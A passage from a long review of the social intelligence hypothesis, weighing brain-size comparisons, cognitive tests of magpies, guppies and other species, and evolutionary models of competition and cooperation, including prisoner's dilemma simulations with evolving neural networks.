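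To find out why such studies disagree, Wartel and colleagues ran a model for each of the 63 possible combinations of six predictors: the number of females in a group, the number of males, the percentage of fruit in the diet, lifespan, the age at which females mature, and how often researchers had reported new behaviours in the species. Each predictor appears in 32 of the models. They ran every model for the whole brain and again for the neocortex, always including female body weight.

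In the 32 models of whole-brain size, fruit in the diet was significant in 26 and the number of females in only 4. In the 32 models of neocortex size, the number of females was significant in all and fruit in none. Using the same species and method, a researcher would probably have concluded that diet matters if they measured whole brains and that social life matters if they measured the neocortex.

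Wartel and colleagues did not present the neocortex result as confirming the social brain hypothesis. Researchers have tested so many variables against the same brain data that some will appear significant by chance. With six predictors and two brain measures, a simple correction for multiple tests would lower the significance threshold from 0.05 to about 0.004. The p-values for the number of females ranged from 0.0003 to 0.015, so only some of the 32 models would pass. The result is still the most consistent in their study, and it deserves more weight than a single significant correlation.

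The results also depended on the data used. When Wartel and colleagues kept DeCasien's figures for diet and groups but replaced endocranial volumes with measurements of actual brains, group size became a significant predictor of brain size and diet did not. When they kept the endocranial volumes and updated the other figures, neither was significant.

It is not obvious which brain data are better. Dunbar objects that endocranial volume includes fluid-filled spaces, and that researchers often take a species' brain and body sizes from different populations. Chambers and colleagues prefer endocranial volume because preserving a brain can change its weight. Skulls are also available for many more species. Shultz and Dunbar (2022), in *Socioecological complexity in primate groups and its cognitive correlates*, rejected DeCasien's diet data because the categories were inconsistent and disagreed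 with other published figures, and used Powell's data instead.

The overlap between social, dietary and other measures also makes each estimate less precise. If two predictors have a correlation of r, including both multiplies the variance of each estimate by 1/(1 − r²). With r = 0.8, the variance is about 2.8 times as large and the standard error about 1.7 times as large. An effect of group size that was three standard errors from zero on its own would then be only 1.8 standard errors from zero if its size did not change, and no longer significant. Wartel and colleagues found that the variance inflation factor stayed below 10, a common cut-off, but a factor of 10 would more than triple the standard errors, which could easily hide a real effect.

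Adding more variables can also change what a model measures. If large brains take a long time to grow, and slow growth leads to a long life, lifespan is partly a consequence of brain size. A model that holds lifespan constant then removes some of the differences in brain size it is supposed to explain. Statistical scores can show which model predicts best, but not which variables are causes and which are consequences.

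### Brains shaped by past ways of life

To avoid the usual assumption that brains adapt immediately to a new diet or society, Grabowski and colleagues reconstructed the diets and mating systems of ancestral primates. In their model, brain size in each lineage changed at a rate that depended on its way of life at the time. The predicted brain size of a living species therefore reflects all its ancestors' ways of life, weighted by how long each lasted.

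One comparison involved species that do not live mainly on leaves. In some, each male's range overlaps those of several females who live apart. In others, several males and females live and mate in one group. The model predicts that over the whole 73 million years of the primate tree, brains would become about three times as large under the group system as under the dispersed one. This difference is 1.11 on the logarithmic scale, so a lineage that switched to the group system 10 million years ago would have gained only 1.11 × 10/73, or 0.15, which means a brain about 16% larger. A standard comparison would treat this lineage the same as one that had lived in groups for all 73 million years.

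Across all 128 species, the best model included leaf-eating, mating system and group size, and explained about a third of the variation in brain size that remained after accounting for body size. Leaf-eating was associated with smaller brains. For species whose groups contain several breeding males and females, a switch to eating leaves predicted brains almost 50% smaller over the length of the evolutionary tree. The estimate was −0.67 on the logarithmic scale, with a standard error of 0.54, so this difference is very uncertain.

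These results change how DeCasien's finding should be interpreted. The common ancestor of monkeys and apes probably ate fruit, so the difference in brain size between fruit-eaters and leaf-eaters may have arisen because brains shrank in lineages that switched to eating leaves. Digesting leaves requires a large gut, which may leave less energy for the brain. Alternatively, the mental demands of finding fruit may keep brains large, and leaf-eaters no longer face those demands.

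The social findings in *Both Diet and Sociality Affect Primate Brain-Size Evolution* support Dunbar less than the title might suggest. Species with complex mating systems tended to have larger brains, but group size, Dunbar's own measure, had a small negative effect, with a doubling predicting a brain 2.7% smaller. This effect came from lemurs and their relatives, for which a doubling predicted a brain 17% smaller. Group size might have predicted brain size better if the model had left out mating system, because the two overlap. But a theory about the difficulty of managing large groups should predict that group size has some effect even among species with the same mating system.

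The effects of diet and mating system were also hard to separate. Among monkeys and apes that did not live mainly on leaves, brain size increased fastest in species with harems, where one male lives with several females. But when Grabowski and colleagues left diet out of the model, brain size increased more slowly in species with harems than in those whose groups had several males. This may partly explain why earlier studies disagreed about mating systems.

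Results also differed between branches of the primates. In 32 species of monkeys from the Americas, diet and mating system explained 93% of the variation in brain size left after accounting for body size, and brains closed half the gap to their optimum size in about 1.3 million years. The close fit is weaker evidence than it seems, because the model fitted six combinations of diet and mating system to just 32 species, many of which inherited their way of life from the same few ancestors. Still, if brains adapt at different speeds in different branches, a study's conclusion can depend on which branches it samples most heavily.

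### Should researchers correct for body size?

Shultz and Dunbar think much of the disagreement comes from the choice between absolute and relative brain size. They gathered 44 published analyses and counted how many found a significant link for each brain measure:

| Type of variable | Absolute brain size | Neocortex ratio | Relative brain size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social organisation | 3 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 7 of 15 |
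| Behaviour and performance on tests | 8 of 9 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 9 |
| Ecology | 0 of 2 | 1 of 5 | 6 of 7 for leaf-eating, 3 of 13 for other measures |

They concluded that absolute brain size and the neocortex follow social life and thinking, while relative brain size follows diet and the pace of life. The conclusion about diet rests mainly on leaf-eating. Relative brain size was usually smaller in leaf-eating species, but it was seldom significantly linked to the percentage of fruit in the diet, home range or the other ecological measures. Only two analyses tested ecology against absolute brain size, too few to show that diet has no influence on it.

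Shultz and Dunbar also combined the p-values across studies, giving more weight to those with more species. This method can turn several weak results into a strong one. For example, two equally weighted results of p = 0.06 combine to about 0.008 if they are independent. But many of these studies used the same brains, so they are not independent. Researchers may also have left out nonsignificant results. Shultz and Dunbar acknowledge both problems and urge caution.

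They then ran a path analysis, a method for estimating how several variables influence one another. For each variable, they searched for the combination of the others that predicted it best. Using Powell's data, they found that body size, group size and fruit-eating together best predicted the size of the whole brain. In a smaller set of species, group size and the size of the rest of the brain best predicted neocortex size. More fruit-eating was associated with a larger rest of the brain but a smaller neocortex.

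This analysis doesn't fit the division in their synthesis. Group size and fruit both mattered in the whole-brain model, even though it included body size and so was about relative brain size. The model's arrows are also weaker evidence about causes than they appear. In ordinary regression, the correlation between two variables after allowing for all the others is the same whichever one is the outcome. An arrow may point only one way because of how the search chose its variables, so it doesn't establish which trait changed first.

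Jerison corrected for body size because large bodies need more brain to run them. Another reason to correct for it is that body size and group size tend to rise together. If bodies grew as a defence against predators, for example, brains and groups could both increase without either affecting the other. Researchers who used absolute brain size could then mistake the correlation for evidence that social life enlarges brains.

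Shultz and Dunbar reply that correcting for body size changes the question. An animal thinks with its whole brain, and they report that absolute brain size or neocortex ratio predicts performance on cognitive tests better than relative brain size does. They regard relative size as a guide to the burden of growing a large brain. Relative size can also change when only the body does. If a species started eating leaves and became 20% heavier as its gut expanded, but its brain stayed the same size, its relative brain size would fall by about 10%, given the slope of 0.56 that Grabowski and colleagues estimated.

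In 2026 Dunbar used this argument to dismiss two studies that had found no link between brain size and group size, saying that they had tested constraints, not selection. But his own article from that year reported that species with larger relative brain size live in larger groups. If relative brain size can show only constraints, this finding isn't evidence about selection either.

Researchers need to correct for body size if it affects both brain size and group size. But if a larger brain favours a larger body, as Dunbar suggests, the correction removes part of the effect they want to measure. Both may be true, in which case no single regression on living species can reliably estimate how brain size and group size are related.

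The two measures are also difficult to separate because brain and body size are so closely related. Shultz and Dunbar tested whether brain size predicted a score for complex social and foraging behaviour. On its own, brain size had an estimated effect of 0.44, with a standard error of 0.11. When they added body size, the estimate barely changed, at 0.45, but the standard error rose to 0.56, so the effect was no longer significant. This is poor evidence that relative brain size has no connection with complex behaviour, because the data couldn't separate the effects of brain and body size.

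### Could diet have paid for a social brain?

Correlations among living species count against the claim that group size is the only important cause of differences in brain size, which predicts that leaf-eating species should not have smaller brains than fruit-eating species with similar bodies and groups. They also count against the claim that diet explains everything, since mating system should then not improve predictions of brain size once diet is in the model. But correlations don't show which trait changed first, and Dunbar and Shultz acknowledge that nearly all the evidence in this field is correlational.

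At least three accounts could explain the link between fruit and large brains. Finding fruit may have selected for larger brains, which animals later used in their social lives. Social life may have selected for larger brains, and those species then had to find richer food. Or only species that already ate fruit may have been able to support the larger brains that social life made useful. Dunbar favours the second account. In his 2026 comparison of species pairs, the species with the larger brain for its body size tended to eat more fruit, but the other two accounts also predict this.

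Shultz and Dunbar argued from evolutionary history that primate brains first grew to cope with groups and that sophisticated foraging came later. Stable groups appeared when primates moved from nighttime to daytime activity, while tool use and the extraction of hidden food occur in only a few lineages, most of them fairly recent. This is a good argument against tool use as the original cause of larger brains, but not against foraging for fruit. Grabowski and colleagues think fruit was probably the ancestral diet of monkeys and apes, so the problem of finding it may be about as old as their groups.

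If social life makes larger brains useful and diet supplies the energy for them, this could also explain some of the conflicting results. Suppose that brains are useful up to a size of 60 units in small groups, 80 in medium groups and 100 in large ones. A diet of fruit can support a brain of up to 100 units, but a diet of leaves only 70. If each species evolves the largest brain that is useful and that its diet can support, fruit-eaters will have brains of 60, 80 and 100 units, and leaf-eaters 60, 70 and 70. The difference between small and large groups is then 40 units among fruit-eaters but only 10 among leaf-eaters. Diet makes no difference in small groups but a difference of 30 units in large ones. Two studies could therefore disagree about the importance of group size simply because one included more leaf-eaters.

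Researchers could test this by asking whether group size has a stronger effect on brain size in species with richer diets. A model that only adds the effect of diet to the effect of group size would not detect this pattern. The test would not show what large brains were for, because the roles in the example could be reversed. A large brain might be useful for finding scattered fruit, while the protection of a group lets animals live long enough to benefit from a brain that grows slowly. To choose between these accounts, researchers need to know what animals with larger brains, or more demanding social lives, can do better.

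## Do animals with more demanding social lives perform better on tests of thinking?

Researchers can give animals problems and see which ones solve them, instead of measuring their brains. They have compared species with different social lives, compared members of the same species that live in larger and smaller groups, and followed young animals as they grow up.

### Support on average

Speechley, Ashton and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-analyses reveal support for the Social Intelligence Hypothesis*, pooled 584 results from 103 studies of animals in 17 orders (broad groups such as the primates). They found support for the hypothesis in comparisons between and within species and in studies of development. The size of the effect did not differ significantly between studies of brains and studies of performance, between captive and wild animals, or between group size and other measures of social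 life.

That is broad support, but an average of published results will be too high if researchers mostly publish the positive ones. Mizuno, Pollo and colleagues examined 28 papers that had pooled results on animal cognition, in *The statistical fragility of animal cognition findings*. Of 31 average effects that were significant at first, 18 lost significance after a correction for publication bias. With the same correction, a typical study had about a 9% chance of detecting the effect it tested for, and significant results exaggerated the true effect nearly eightfold.

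These figures describe the field in general, so they don't show that the findings about social life are wrong. But when studies have so little statistical power, a long run of positive results is a warning sign. *An intraspecific appraisal of the social intelligence hypothesis* (Ashton, Thornton and Ridley, 2018) lists 22 studies of how social life affects thinking or the brain within a species, and 19 of them reported a positive effect. The list was meant as a sample, which may explain some of the imbalance. Several of the studies compared animals in groups with animals raised alone. Isolation is very stressful for a social animal, so a poor score may reflect the damage isolation does rather than the mental demands of living in a group.

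### The Australian magpies

The best-known study of wild animals avoids the problem of isolation because all its subjects lived in groups. Ashton, Ridley and colleagues (2018), in *Cognitive performance is linked to group size and affects fitness*, tested 56 adult magpies from 14 groups of 3 to 12 members in Western Australia.

Each bird faced four tasks, with mozzarella as the reward. The first measured inhibitory control, the ability to hold back an obvious but useless response. The cheese lay in the middle of a transparent tube, and a bird passed once it had gone round to an open end three times in a row without pecking at the wall. In the associative learning task, the bird had to learn whether a light blue or dark blue lid covered the cheese, and it passed when it chose correctly in 10 out of 12 trials. A day later the researchers tested reversal learning by swapping the colours, so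 the bird had to replace the old rule with its opposite. The last task tested whether the bird could remember which of eight covered wells held food.

Birds from larger groups did better on all four tasks. Birds that did well on one task also tended to do well on the others, and a single component accounted for 64.6% of the variation in scores. If the tasks were unrelated, it would account for 25%. If every pair of tasks were equally correlated, 64.6% would correspond to a correlation of about 0.53. When the team repeated the tests two weeks later with equipment that looked different, the birds' scores were very similar to those from the first round.

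However, all birds in a group share the same group size, so the team had only 14 groups to compare, and any other difference between large and small groups could have produced the result. The team ruled out several alternative explanations. Scores did not depend on body size, foraging efficiency or, among adults, wariness of new objects. Birds in large groups did not spend more time on the tasks. Clever birds also could not have been moving into large groups, since the team had never recorded a ringed bird changing group.

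Smulders (2018), in *Smarter through group living?*, asked whether the common factor was cognitive or motivational. A bird that is keener on cheese might pay more attention in every task. The tube task weakens this explanation, because a keener bird should be more tempted to peck straight at the food. But such a bird might also keep trying until it found the way in, so motivation remains a possible explanation.

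The study also found that, among 22 females, those with higher general scores hatched more clutches, produced more fledglings and had more young survive to independence. These links held after the team accounted for group size. The team could not test for the same links in males, because males from outside the group father more than 82% of the chicks. It is also unclear why high-scoring females raised more young. They were no more efficient at foraging (the correlation was 0.06), although they may have chosen better food or protected their young better. Healthy birds might also learn faster and raise more chicks, without one causing the other.

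### Does group life train animals or select for clever ones?

Smulders distinguished two possible explanations for a link between large groups and better performance. Living in a large group might train an individual, or large groups might, over many generations, select for individuals born with more ability. The social intelligence hypothesis is about selection, but the magpie results mostly suggest training.

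Ashton and colleagues tested young magpies 100, 200 and 300 days after they left the nest. Group size made no difference at 100 days, but at 200 and 300 days, birds in larger groups had higher general scores. This delay is some evidence that the birds in large groups hadn't simply inherited more ability, but it isn't conclusive, because inherited differences can also appear late, as the brain matures. Also, scores on the four tasks did not share a common factor at 100 days, so there was no general ability for group size to predict. The samples were small, with 15 birds at 200 days and 10 at 300.

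Speechley, Ashton and colleagues (2025) later repeated only the associative learning task, with 34 fledglings, in *Social Interactions Are Related to Cognitive Development in Western Australian Magpie Fledglings*. They found an effect of group size at 300 days, but not at 100 or 200. They also spent 765 hours recording who interacted with whom. Fledglings that received aggression from more group members, or answered the calls of more group members, learned faster at 300 days, and these measures predicted performance better than group size did.

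This bears more directly on the hypothesis than group size does, because it concerns a bird's actual dealings with others. A magpie in a group of 12 has 11 companions with 55 relationships among them, but it may ignore most of them. Still, the researchers considered a dozen measures of interaction and had the necessary records for only 21 birds, so some measures could have ranked highest by chance. It is also odd that a bird would benefit from aggression. Speechley's team suggests that a young bird that is often attacked has more reason to learn the signs of a coming attack.

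If living in groups trains animals to do better on tests, comparisons between species could be misleading. Suppose two species have the same inherited ability, and each extra companion during youth adds one point to an animal's test score. A species that lives in groups of 15 will then outscore one that lives in groups of 5 by ten points. A correlation between group size and performance across species can't show that selection was responsible unless the animals grew up in similar conditions.

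Selection also needs heritable variation. Breeders use a simple equation for this:

R = h² × S

S is how far the animals that breed differ from the average, h² is heritability (the share of the variation that parents pass on through their genes), and R is the change in the next generation. If the parents solve a task in 5 fewer trials than average and heritability is 0.4, their offspring should need 2 fewer. If heritability is zero, the offspring will be no better than the previous generation, no matter how many more chicks clever birds raise.

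Speechley, Ashton and colleagues (2024), in *Heritability of cognitive performance in wild Western Australian magpies*, compared the associative learning of mothers and their offspring. They found little evidence of a link, while young birds in larger groups again did better, according to the University of Western Australia's *Social smarts trump genetics when it comes to cluey magpies*. *The evolutionary puzzle of cognition* mentions a similar lack of heritable variation in learning in the toutouwai, a New Zealand robin. The clearest evidence of heritable ability in these wild birds comes from mountain chickadees, whose spatial memory, a foraging skill they use to find food they have hidden, is highly heritable.

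This weakens the magpie evidence for an evolutionary claim but doesn't make it irrelevant. The comparison with mothers leaves out the fathers, and a small sample can miss moderate heritability. Past selection may also have removed much of the genetic variation. Most importantly, magpies could have evolved the ability to learn more when they have many companions. Ashton and colleagues ask in their review whether selection can shape how development responds to the social environment. If it did in magpies, the species would have a social adaptation even though the differences between living birds came from their upbringing.

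### Experiments with fish

Researchers can change group size more easily in fish than in wild magpies. Triki, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Social complexity affects cognitive abilities but not brain structure*, kept female guppies for six months in groups of three guppies, six guppies, or three guppies and three splash tetras, a species that lives alongside guppies in the wild. They then moved the fish to separate tanks and tested 80 of them.

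Guppies from groups of six did better at reversal learning than guppies from groups of three. They did no better at learning the original colour or at swimming round into a transparent cylinder without bumping into it. Guppies that had lived with tetras did about as well as those that had lived only with guppies. Neither brain size nor the size of any of the five brain regions the team measured differed between the social arrangements. Guppies with a relatively large telencephalon, the front part of the brain, were better at reversal learning in all the social arrangements.

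An experiment is better evidence of cause than a correlation in the wild, but it isn't clear what caused the benefit here. All the tanks held six litres, so six fish were also twice as crowded as three. The guppies kept in sixes grew less than the others, even though every tank had as much food as the fish would eat. Tetras had roughly the same effect as guppies, so the benefit may have come from having more moving neighbours to react to and had little to do with relationships between guppies. The analysis also treated the 80 fish as independent, although they came from only 30 tanks and tankmates shared conditions.

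Results for other animals are mixed. In work described in Speechley's 2025 paper, the size of the group a daffodil cichlid grew up in affected both its social skills and the relative size of several brain regions. Tree skinks, a kind of lizard, learned equally well whether they grew up alone or with company. Young marmosets that called more often to others made fewer learning errors, but group size made no difference. In one experiment listed by Ashton, Thornton and Ridley, rats raised alone learned better than rats raised in groups.

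### Self-control in 36 species

The largest comparison of how species perform gave little support to the social explanation. In *The evolution of self-control* (2014), Evan MacLean and a large team tested 567 animals from 36 species on two tasks. In the first, as *The comparative science of "self-control"* explains, an animal got used to finding food in one place, then watched someone move it and had to search in the new place. In the second, it learned to take food from the side of an opaque cylinder, then had to do the same with a transparent one without reaching directly for the food.

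Absolute brain volume predicted performance best, and group size was not a strong predictor. *Inhibitory control tests in non‐human animals* adds that species with more varied diets did better, particularly among primates, regardless of group size. This supports the view that flexible foragers need to be able to stop behaviour that used to work. Within one species, however, the same review reports the opposite pattern, as pheasants that did badly on such tasks ate a wider range of foods.

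The cylinder test is similar to the magpies' tube test, yet group size predicted success among magpies and not across species. Both results can be true, because a comparison of species uses one average for each and so hides any effect of living in a larger or smaller group than is usual for the species. The tests also differed slightly. The magpie researchers left out the opaque tube because a bird that had learned to go to the ends might keep doing so when the tube became transparent, and so pass without having to resist an impulse.

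It is also doubtful that the tasks measured self-control in the usual sense of turning down a small reward now for a larger one later. *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation* treats the cylinder task as a test of something simpler, stopping a movement that brings no reward. The three species matched great apes on it despite having much smaller brains. *Are parrots poor at motor self-regulation* points out that MacLean's team had tested very few birds, and that absolute brain size may be a poor guide when comparing animals as distantly related as birds and apes.

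Dunbar and Shultz (2025), in *Self-control has a social role in primates, but not in other mammals*, reanalysed the data and reached a different conclusion about primates, arguing that monkeys and apes need self-control mainly to keep their groups together. If so, self-control should correlate with group size and the distance the group travels each day, since large groups on long journeys are more likely to break up. If primates need self-control mainly for foraging, it should correlate with the amount of fruit in their diet and the size of their home range. Dunbar and Shultz also showed that five tasks other researchers had used to test inhibition fell into two sets, so a result may depend on which set a researcher uses.

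Dunbar and Shultz make a good point about the tasks. But their argument for a social function depends heavily on treating daily travel as a social measure, and they acknowledge that it looks like a foraging one. They reason that group size largely determines how far a group has to walk to feed everyone. The distance between fruit trees must matter too, however, so a link between self-control and long journeys fits either a social or a foraging explanation. As in Dunbar's other recent work, they did not correct for shared descent.

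Some smaller comparisons support the social hypothesis. The review by Ashton, Thornton and Ridley cites a study in which primates whose groups keep splitting and re-forming showed better inhibitory control than primates in stable groups. It also cites work in which pinyon jays, very sociable members of the crow family, did better than less sociable relatives at reversal learning and transitive inference. Transitive inference means working out that A outranks C from knowing that A outranks B and B outranks C. Among lemurs, MacLean and colleagues found that group size predicted social but not nonsocial skills. Even in the social tests, the lemurs as a group did not score above chance on the hardest one, which involved the eyes and mouth.

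### Hyenas, orangutans and crows

Spotted hyenas live in large clans with a strict order of rank, somewhat like baboons, so they can be used to test the hypothesis outside the primates. *Questioning the social intelligence hypothesis* (2007), by Kay Holekamp, a zoologist who studies hyenas, reviews findings that conflict with it. But Triki and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Johnson-Ulrich and Holekamp among those linking a complex social life to better inhibitory control, so hyenas are not a simple counterexample. A better test of the evolutionary claim would compare spotted hyenas with less sociable hyena species that had grown up under similar conditions.

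Solitary animals that think well are harder for the hypothesis to explain. Orangutans spend much of their lives alone, but like other great apes they are among the best animals at waiting for a larger reward. Humphrey suggested that they inherited their ability from more sociable ancestors, which remains hard to check. The little owl, which is not a social species, has one of the largest forebrains of any bird relative to the rest of its brain, though brain size is weaker evidence than performance. Neither animal refutes the hypothesis if social life is only one of several causes of intelligence, but they do show that an able species need not have a demanding social life now.

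Crows and parrots pose a different problem for the hypothesis, because they rival apes in tests of self-control but their most important relationship is usually with one long-term partner. Some researchers have proposed that such a partnership is itself demanding, because each bird has to coordinate with the other and keep track of what it does. Jackdaws stay close to their partners even while flying among hundreds of other birds, so they must at least be able to pick them out. But if living in a large group and living in a pair both count as demanding, it is difficult to think of a social life that would not. Researchers need a way to specify in advance which social lives require more thinking.

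### When company makes life simpler

*The coevolution of cognition and sociality* tries to measure how demanding a social life is by how much uncertainty it creates. Cognition is useful because it helps an animal predict what will happen. Information theory measures uncertainty in bits with the formula H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each outcome, and uncertainty is highest when the outcomes are equally likely. If a companion might respond to an approach in four equally likely ways, the uncertainty is 2 bits. If one response has a probability of 85% and the other three 5% each, it falls to about 0.85 bits. An animal with predictable companions therefore has less to work out, however many companions it has.

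Companions also reduce uncertainty about the rest of the world. Their alarm calls reveal predators and their movements reveal food, so a social animal can sometimes manage with less knowledge of its own. It often doesn't need to know who gave the signal, because fleeing is safest whoever raised the alarm. Dolphins can recognise members of their wider group by the sounds they make, without remembering how each one behaved.

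On this view, group life demands more thinking when the same animals meet repeatedly, behave differently from one another and want different things. For example, in one species of paper wasp, several queens may nest together and compete, and they recognise one another's faces, while queens of a closely related species nest alone and don't recognise one another's faces.

This could also explain why magpies differ from pied babblers, African birds that also breed cooperatively. Babblers' performance on similar tests of learning and inhibitory control was unrelated to group size. Babbler groups consist of relatives, and only the dominant birds breed while the others help them, so there is little to negotiate. In a magpie group, several females breed, many members are not close relatives, and each bird can choose how much to help. The smaller brains of group-living woodpeckers and of mammals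 in stable cooperative groups fit the same pattern.

The argument also applies to pairs, where it weakens the idea that partnership is demanding. If two birds raise all their young together and neither mates with anyone else, each benefits from being as predictable as possible to the other. Their lives might still be complicated if they had to balance their partner's needs against those of other companions.

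The idea is more precise than counting group members, but so far it mostly explains results that researchers already had. Magpies and babblers differ in many ways besides conflicts of interest, and if the results had been reversed, someone could have argued that babblers need to think hard because they cooperate so closely. Animals also choose whom to approach, help or avoid, so their minds partly create the society that is supposed to have shaped them. Researchers would therefore expect a correlation between social life and thinking ability whichever came first.

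### What a decisive test would have to measure

A good test would start by measuring how demanding a social life is without looking at brains or test scores. Researchers could record how animals respond to one another and calculate how much knowing the individuals and their history improves predictions of each response. They would also need to show that better predictions benefit the animals, for example by bringing more help or fewer injuries. They could do the same calculation for food, measuring how much remembering past visits improves predictions of where to eat. That would put social and ecological problems on the same scale, as Byrne hoped.

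The animals would then need several tests, some with companions and some without, using different rewards so that a preference for one food is not mistaken for intelligence. To separate the effects of training and inheritance, researchers could swap eggs or chicks between large and small groups. Young birds moved from small groups to large ones should come to perform like their new companions if group life trains them, but should still resemble their parents if the difference is inherited. Ashton, Thornton and Ridley recommend such swaps, but note that they may work in the wild only where birds breed at the same time and accept strangers' young.

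Even a successful swap would only explain differences within a species. To test the evolutionary claim, researchers would have to raise sociable and less sociable related species in groups of the same size, with the same food, and see whether the sociable species still did better. They would need many such pairs, because two species always differ in other ways. Researchers could instead let the difference evolve in guppies, which mature in about three months and have already been bred for larger brains. Some populations could live among familiar companions and others among changing rivals for many generations, all with the same food and density. If descendants of the populations with changing rivals did better after growing up in identical conditions, social life would have selected for the ability.

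## Can social competition or cooperation drive intelligence upward?

Breeding guppies for many generations would take years, and nobody can rerun the evolution of apes, so researchers turn hypotheses into equations or computer programs and see what evolves. These models can show whether competition or cooperation could enlarge brains despite the disadvantages of larger brains, a question Humphrey left open in his ratchet argument, but not whether social life did enlarge primate brains. The results depend on which traits the modellers allow to evolve and on the disadvantages and benefits they assign to intelligence.

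### Rivals who invent and copy tricks

Gavrilets and Vose (2006), in *The dynamics of Machiavellian intelligence*, simulated populations of about 50 to 150 individuals in which males compete for mates using learned social strategies, such as deceiving a rival or forming an alliance. Two inherited traits evolve, both starting at zero. Learning ability affects how fast a male picks up strategies from others, and cerebral capacity affects how many he can hold.

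Both traits make an individual less likely to survive to adulthood. The chance of surviving is:

v = exp{−½[(a/2)² + (C/2)²]}

Here a is learning ability and C is capacity, each as a fraction of its maximum. When both are at their maximum, v is 0.78, so 22% of individuals with a full-sized brain die because of it before they can breed.

In return, males with more and better strategies win more contests. In the default version, a male who wins every contest is ten times as likely to father an infant as one who wins half, and a male who loses every contest fathers none. Even a small edge helps, as winning 60% of contests makes a male 1.8 times as likely to father an infant as winning 50%. If a full-sized brain gave a male that edge, males with the genes for it would do about 1.4 times as well as other males, after accounting for the deaths it causes. Females with these genes would do only 0.78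 times as well as other females, because in this model they suffer the added deaths without any benefit. The average is about 1.1, so the genes would still spread.

For thousands of generations, almost nothing changed in the simulations. Learning ability and capacity are useless without each other, and both are useless until companions have something worth copying. Eventually the two traits appeared together by chance and lasted long enough for strategies to spread. Capacity and the number of strategies then rose sharply, and learning ability also increased. Gavrilets and Vose concluded that considerable cognitive abilities could evolve in 10,000 to 20,000 generations, or about 230,000 to 460,000 years if a generation lasts 23 years.

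So the ratchet can work, at least when social success brings many more offspring. It doesn't seem to need extreme inequality. When Gavrilets and Vose cut the top male's advantage from 20 to 5, average capacity fell only from 57 to 47.5 strategies, out of a possible 64. But capacity tended to rise close to whatever maximum they had set, so we can't use the model to predict how large a brain competition would produce. The strategies also became simpler over time, because simple ones spread faster even though complex ones brought more benefit to the males who knew them. The simulated males ended up with many simple strategies, which falls short of the creative reasoning that Humphrey wanted to explain.

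It is also doubtful that the model is specific to social intelligence. *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* suggests that it might equally be a model of culture, and *Runaway brain‐culture coevolution as a reason for larger brains* argues that almost any skill could drive the same process if it is hard to learn, passes from one individual to another and leads to more offspring. If good hunters father more infants, for example, hunting techniques could replace social tricks in the model without changing the equations.

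### A prisoner's dilemma in ten rounds

Other modellers have studied how to decide whom to help. They usually start with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In *Cooperation and the evolution of intelligence* (McNally, Brown and Jackson, 2012), two cooperators get 6 points each and two defectors get 2 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 7 and the cooperator gets 1. Defecting always earns a player one point more, whatever the partner does, but if both defect, they each get 2 points instead of the 6 they would have got by cooperating.

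Repeating the game makes memory useful. A player using the strategy called tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's last move. Over ten rounds, the player on the left of each row scores:

| Player | Against an unconditional cooperator | Against tit-for-tat | Against a defector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 60 | 60 | 10 |
| Tit-for-tat | 60 | 60 | 19 |
| Always defects | 70 | 25 | 20 |

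If half of a player's partners use tit-for-tat and half always defect, unconditional cooperation earns an average of 35 points, tit-for-tat 39.5 and defection 22.5. Remembering a partner's last move therefore earns 4.5 points more than cooperating unconditionally, and a brain that can do it provides a net benefit if growing and running it uses up less than that gain.

The value of memory, however, depends on how partners behave. If nobody defects, memory gives no advantage. If nearly everyone defects, tit-for-tat scores 19 against a typical partner, while a defector scores 20. Even ignoring the burden of memory, tit-for-tat does better than defection only if more than one partner in 36 also uses it.

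A longer memory is useful when players make mistakes. *Evolution of strategies in iterated games* explains that tit-for-tat won two famous computer tournaments but copes badly with errors. After an accidental defection, two tit-for-tat players take turns exploiting each other, and their average score falls from 6 points a round to 4. A player who remembers two moves, and retaliates only after two defections in a row, avoids this.

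Suppose a cheat always defects but hides it, so that a tit-for-tat partner mistakes the defection for cooperation 90% of the time. The cheat gets 7 points in the first round and an average of 6.5 in each of the other nine, or 65.5 in total. If the cheat loses 2 points by hiding, that leaves 63.5, which is more than the 60 that each of two honest cooperators would get. The victim gets only 10.9.

A partner who detects cheating better, and is fooled only half the time, gets 14.5 points from the same cheat, a gain of 3.6, while the cheat's score drops to 45.5. If better detection takes 1 point per partner off a player's score, it is still worth having as long as more than 28% of partners are cheats. But if cheating stops being beneficial, cheats become rare, and players with better detection keep losing points for an ability they hardly use. An arms race can therefore end even if each step in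 it was beneficial.

### Neural networks that play the game

McNally and colleagues let the players evolve as small artificial neural networks. Each network received both players' payoffs from the previous round and produced a probability of cooperating in the next. Between input and output, it could have up to ten nodes for computation and ten for memory. They measured intelligence by the number of these nodes. A network with none always cooperated or always defected.

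Each generation had 50 networks, which all played one another and reproduced in proportion to their scores. Random mutations added or removed nodes and changed the connections between them. Each node lowered a network's score by 0.01 points a round, so even the largest network lost only 0.2 points, about 3% of what two cooperators earn. McNally and colleagues ran the simulation ten times for 50,000 generations. They repeated this with the snowdrift game, in which both players share the benefits of cooperation, as in a joint hunt, and doing the work alone is better than nobody doing it.

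Networks resembling tit-for-tat evolved on their own. Some retaliated only after two or more defections, and others cooperated at first and then defected. Selection for intelligence was strongest when cooperation was rising from a low level, because networks that could tell partners apart directed their cooperation to those that returned it. Once cooperation was common, simple networks that always cooperated could spread, and defectors or less cooperative strategies then exploited them.

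There was also an arms race in which intelligent competitors favoured still greater intelligence, but only under some conditions. In the prisoner's dilemma, when more than half of all moves were cooperative, selection for intelligence was stronger in generations with more tit-for-tat players (a correlation of 0.55). When cooperation was rarer, the correlation was slightly negative. In the snowdrift game, the correlation was positive overall, at 0.20.

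In the prisoner's dilemma, more intelligent populations cooperated somewhat less on average (a correlation of −0.23). In the snowdrift game, intelligence and average cooperation were almost unrelated (the correlation of 0.009 was statistically significant but negligible). Intelligence mostly made the highest levels of cooperation higher and the lowest lower, since the same abilities that let networks find good partners also let them exploit trusting ones.

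These simulations are better evidence for the social intelligence hypothesis than a verbal argument, because McNally and colleagues did not build in a reward for intelligence. But the networks did nothing except play one game, and larger brains reduced their fitness only slightly. The result shows that repeated dilemmas can select for some intelligence, but not whether they do so more strongly than finding food does. McNally and colleagues add that close kinship may limit the evolution of intelligence, because relatives can evolve to cooperate unconditionally. That would fit the small brains of some birds that live in family groups.

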